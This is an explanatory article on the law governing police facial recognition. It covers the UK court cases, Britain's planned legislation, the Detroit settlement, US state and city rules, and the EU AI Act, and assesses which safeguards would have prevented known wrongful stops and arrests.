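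Washington State requires suppliers to open their software to independent tests. If a test finds unfair differences between groups, the supplier must produce a plan to reduce them. The tests give outsiders evidence they couldn't otherwise get, but police can still misuse a match from software that passes.

### Who can be on a watchlist, and where can cameras go?

Bridges also won on privacy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police need rules clear enough to stop officers from scanning people on a whim. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in the next major case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, that the South Wales rules allowed a watchlist to include anyone "where intelligence is required" and had no criteria for choosing locations.

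Bridges failed to show that the scans were disproportionate. The appeal judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that the same effect on many other people did not give it more weight. That ruling makes it hard to challenge a harm that is small for each person but large in total.

The next case concerned Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who helps keep young people in London away from violence. On 23 February 2024, police stopped him after cameras near London Bridge matched him to a picture of his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson.

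The officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to the judgment, they confirmed who he was from a passport photograph on his phone, but Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police".

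The Metropolitan Police paid Thompson a settlement and he withdrew the part of his claim about the stop, so no court decided whether the stop was lawful. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, continued with a challenge to the policy that had replaced the force's old one in September 2024.

The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: in crime or missing person hotspots, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where police have specific intelligence that someone they seek will be at a location. Each situation has its own rules on who may be on the watchlist. In a crime hotspot, for example, police can look for people suspected of the types of offence common there and for anyone wanted by the courts. A senior officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate.

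A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Because police rank areas within each command, even the safest part of London has hotspots. The claimants' expert calculated that police could place cameras in up to 62% of London, counting only roads and paths. The force said hotspots cover 25% of the city, and the places within them where a camera could stand cover 7.6%.

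The court upheld the policy in April 2026. It held that the size of the area did not matter, because a rule can cover most of a city and still be clear. The judges also rejected the claim that the rules left too much discretion to individual officers, since the limits on purpose, people and places work together. They did not decide whether scanning so many people was necessary or proportionate, because the claimants had not asked them to.

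The policy's limits on who can be put on a watchlist are looser than they sound. In 130 deployments after the policy took effect, the average watchlist had 15,537 names, and the cameras found about nine of those people each time. Some watchlists were exactly the same size, which suggests that police used one list in several places. The judges accepted that this might have happened but said it concerned how police applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful.

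### Discrimination remains untested

The claimants made no claim under the equality duty. They argued that police might place cameras disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations. The judges said this was "no more than faintly asserted", though they accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that London's cameras treat ethnic groups fairly.

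The evidence on bias also went unchallenged. A police witness told the court that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and nobody directed the judges to the text of the laboratory's report. At the threshold in question, all six volunteers who triggered a false alert were Black or Asian, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

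The witness cited Thornton Heath, a crime hotspot where the cameras scanned only about nine faces a minute, to show that police choose locations by crime rather than by crowd size. Green Party researchers had singled out the same area, among others, for its large Black population. A discrimination claim would also have made the judges ask whether crime fully explained the choice of Thornton Heath.

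William Page, who teaches law at the University of Birmingham, wrote on the legal blog Inforrm that the weak argument on discrimination was a missed opportunity. He also noted that the court had declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras like those in Croydon.

Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case. It is unclear whether the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear it. An appeal on the same grounds would still not test the equality duty.

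The legal challenge failed, but it may have helped change police rules. Big Brother Watch says in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* that its challenge led police to review their rules and remove broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of wanted people. The judgment shows that the force had decided on a review in March 2024, ten weeks before Thompson and Carlo filed their claim. But after they filed, the force admitted that parts of the old policy were unclear.

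### Britain's planned law

Britain has no law written specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies. In November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would legislate.

The plan would replace several existing oversight roles with one independent regulator, which could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to follow a new statutory code and use software that had passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A separate code would cover businesses. The Home Office also said new software for retrospective searches would be available to forces from 2027.

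Under the plan, police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people "could be present in an area". With 15,000 names on a watchlist, that is true of almost any busy street in London. The rule would restrict police much more if they had to expect a particular person, or if the watchlist were limited to people suspected of serious crimes.

Civil society groups had asked for tighter limits. Big Brother Watch wants live cameras reserved for the most serious cases. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked for a law covering any technology used to identify or profile people and any public body that enforces the law, including the tax and benefits authorities. In June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter setting out what they considered the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

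The government has accepted some of this. Its framework would apply to other public bodies as well as police, and Parliament could add new technologies later, which the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But the government's announcement contains no list of serious offences and no requirement for anyone outside the police to approve a deployment.

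The commissioner, William Webster, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. The government has not explained how it will define necessity and proportionality, which rules will be in the law itself and which in the code, or whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote in mid-November.

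### What must police do after a match?

Robert Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit addresses the mistakes that led to his arrest. Police there may not arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a search followed by a photo line-up. They also may not hold a line-up after a search unless they have independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

This second rule matters because a line-up after a face search tends to repeat the software's mistake. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and a review of every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

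Several states have weaker rules.

| Place | What the rule requires | Could a match and a line-up still be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause | Yes, if a court counts the line-up as further evidence |
| Maine | A match can't establish probable cause without other evidence | Yes, for the same reason |
| Maryland | Police need additional, independently obtained evidence | Perhaps, depending on whether a court considers the line-up independent |
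| Virginia | Police can't cite a match to establish probable cause for a warrant | Yes, if they cite only the line-up |
| Detroit | Police need independent evidence before they hold a line-up | No |

Virginia's rule could even make matters worse. If police leave the match out of a warrant application, the magistrate may see only that a witness picked the suspect from six photographs. The magistrate would have no reason to think that software had chosen that person for looking like the culprit.

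Some states also require disclosure. Washington police must tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition, and Maryland prosecutors must name the system and the databases searched. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to details of the software, its error rates and how the analyst reached the match. Disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it can shorten a wrongful detention and reveal mistakes.

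These rules don't cover most of the country. Florida, where police wrongly arrested Robert Dillon, has no comparable state law. His lawsuit could lead to a settlement like Detroit's, but the settlement would bind only the agencies he is suing.

Under the Metropolitan Police's policy in London, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain someone. They should make further enquiries first, unless they honestly believe they must act at once. They are also expected to approach most people who trigger an alert, so the policy makes an arrest less likely but does little to prevent a stop.

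### Bans in American cities

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Boston, Portland in Oregon, Minneapolis and others followed. A ban prevents both false matches and unwanted correct ones if police obey it.

Police have sometimes worked around city bans on facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A city can prohibit this by banning the use of results as well as the software, but it can't easily detect an informal request.

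Other places have loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but, amid concern about violent crime, relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent offences. Virginia largely stopped local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it again a year later under the rules on accuracy and warrants.

In May 2025, the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's rules did not allow this kind of surveillance. The case supports the fear that limited use will expand. It also shows that a ban on police cameras needs to cover private ones that send alerts to police.

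### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

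Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing the use. Police can look only for specific people, and a judge or independent authority must approve the search in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. London's practice of scanning a shopping street for thousands of people, many of them wanted for theft, would not meet these conditions.

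The rules for retrospective searches are much looser. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval within 48 hours, but they don't need approval for the first attempt to identify a potential suspect from evidence directly linked to a crime. That exception covers the kind of search that led to Williams's arrest. The Act forbids police from making a decision that harms someone based solely on a match, but "solely" has the same weakness as in American laws.

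The Act also requires two trained people to check a match separately before anyone acts on it, although countries can exempt police. Two people approved the false match in Williams's case, so this check does not always catch errors.

Police do not yet have to follow all of these rules. The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025, as has a ban on building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The rules on retrospective searches were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply.

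The legal distinction between live and retrospective searches can matter a great deal to protesters. In March 2025, Hungary passed a law that was used to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition also covers searches made after a short delay, but police who search the footage days later fall under looser rules. The prospect of a later search can deter people from marching about as much as a live one.

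### Which rules would have prevented the known harms?

In the best-documented cases, police could have followed a common safeguard and still harmed an innocent person.

| Case | Rule that would probably have prevented the harm | Safeguard that police could have met anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | No line-up without independent evidence | Two people check the match |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | No line-up without independent evidence | No arrest based solely on a match |
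| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton | Deletion of photographs of people never charged | An officer compares the faces before an arrest |
| Shaun Thompson, London | Officers end the stop once someone shows good identification | No arrest based on an alert alone |

A bias test would probably not have prevented any of these cases. Thompson looked like his brother, and Williams's arrest began with a dark, blurred still. Testing the software would not have revealed Rite Aid's unequal choice of stores either.

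Rules on error rates can still reduce the number of people exposed to these mistakes. The Metropolitan Police raised its match threshold for live facial recognition from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. Between January and early September that year, the cameras gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces. In the following year, they gave about one for every 300,000. The cameras' locations and watchlists also changed, so the higher threshold probably explains much of the ninefold fall, but perhaps not all of it. No law required the force to raise the threshold, and none would stop it from lowering the threshold again.

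The main objection to Detroit's rule is that it will sometimes protect a guilty person. Police who have only a clear video and a good match can't go straight to a line-up. But they can still use the match as a lead and look for a phone record, a vehicle or stolen goods. The rule stops them only when they find nothing else, which is when a wrong match is most dangerous.

Rules also need to be enforced, since many of the 15 American departments that arrested people without independent evidence already had rules against it. Detroit's police have to answer to a court and review their old cases, which gives them a stronger reason to comply than an internal policy would. Britain's proposed regulator could give police there a similar reason by inspecting a sample of arrests that began with a facial recognition match, but the government did not specify in its announcement what evidence police would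 need before making an arrest.
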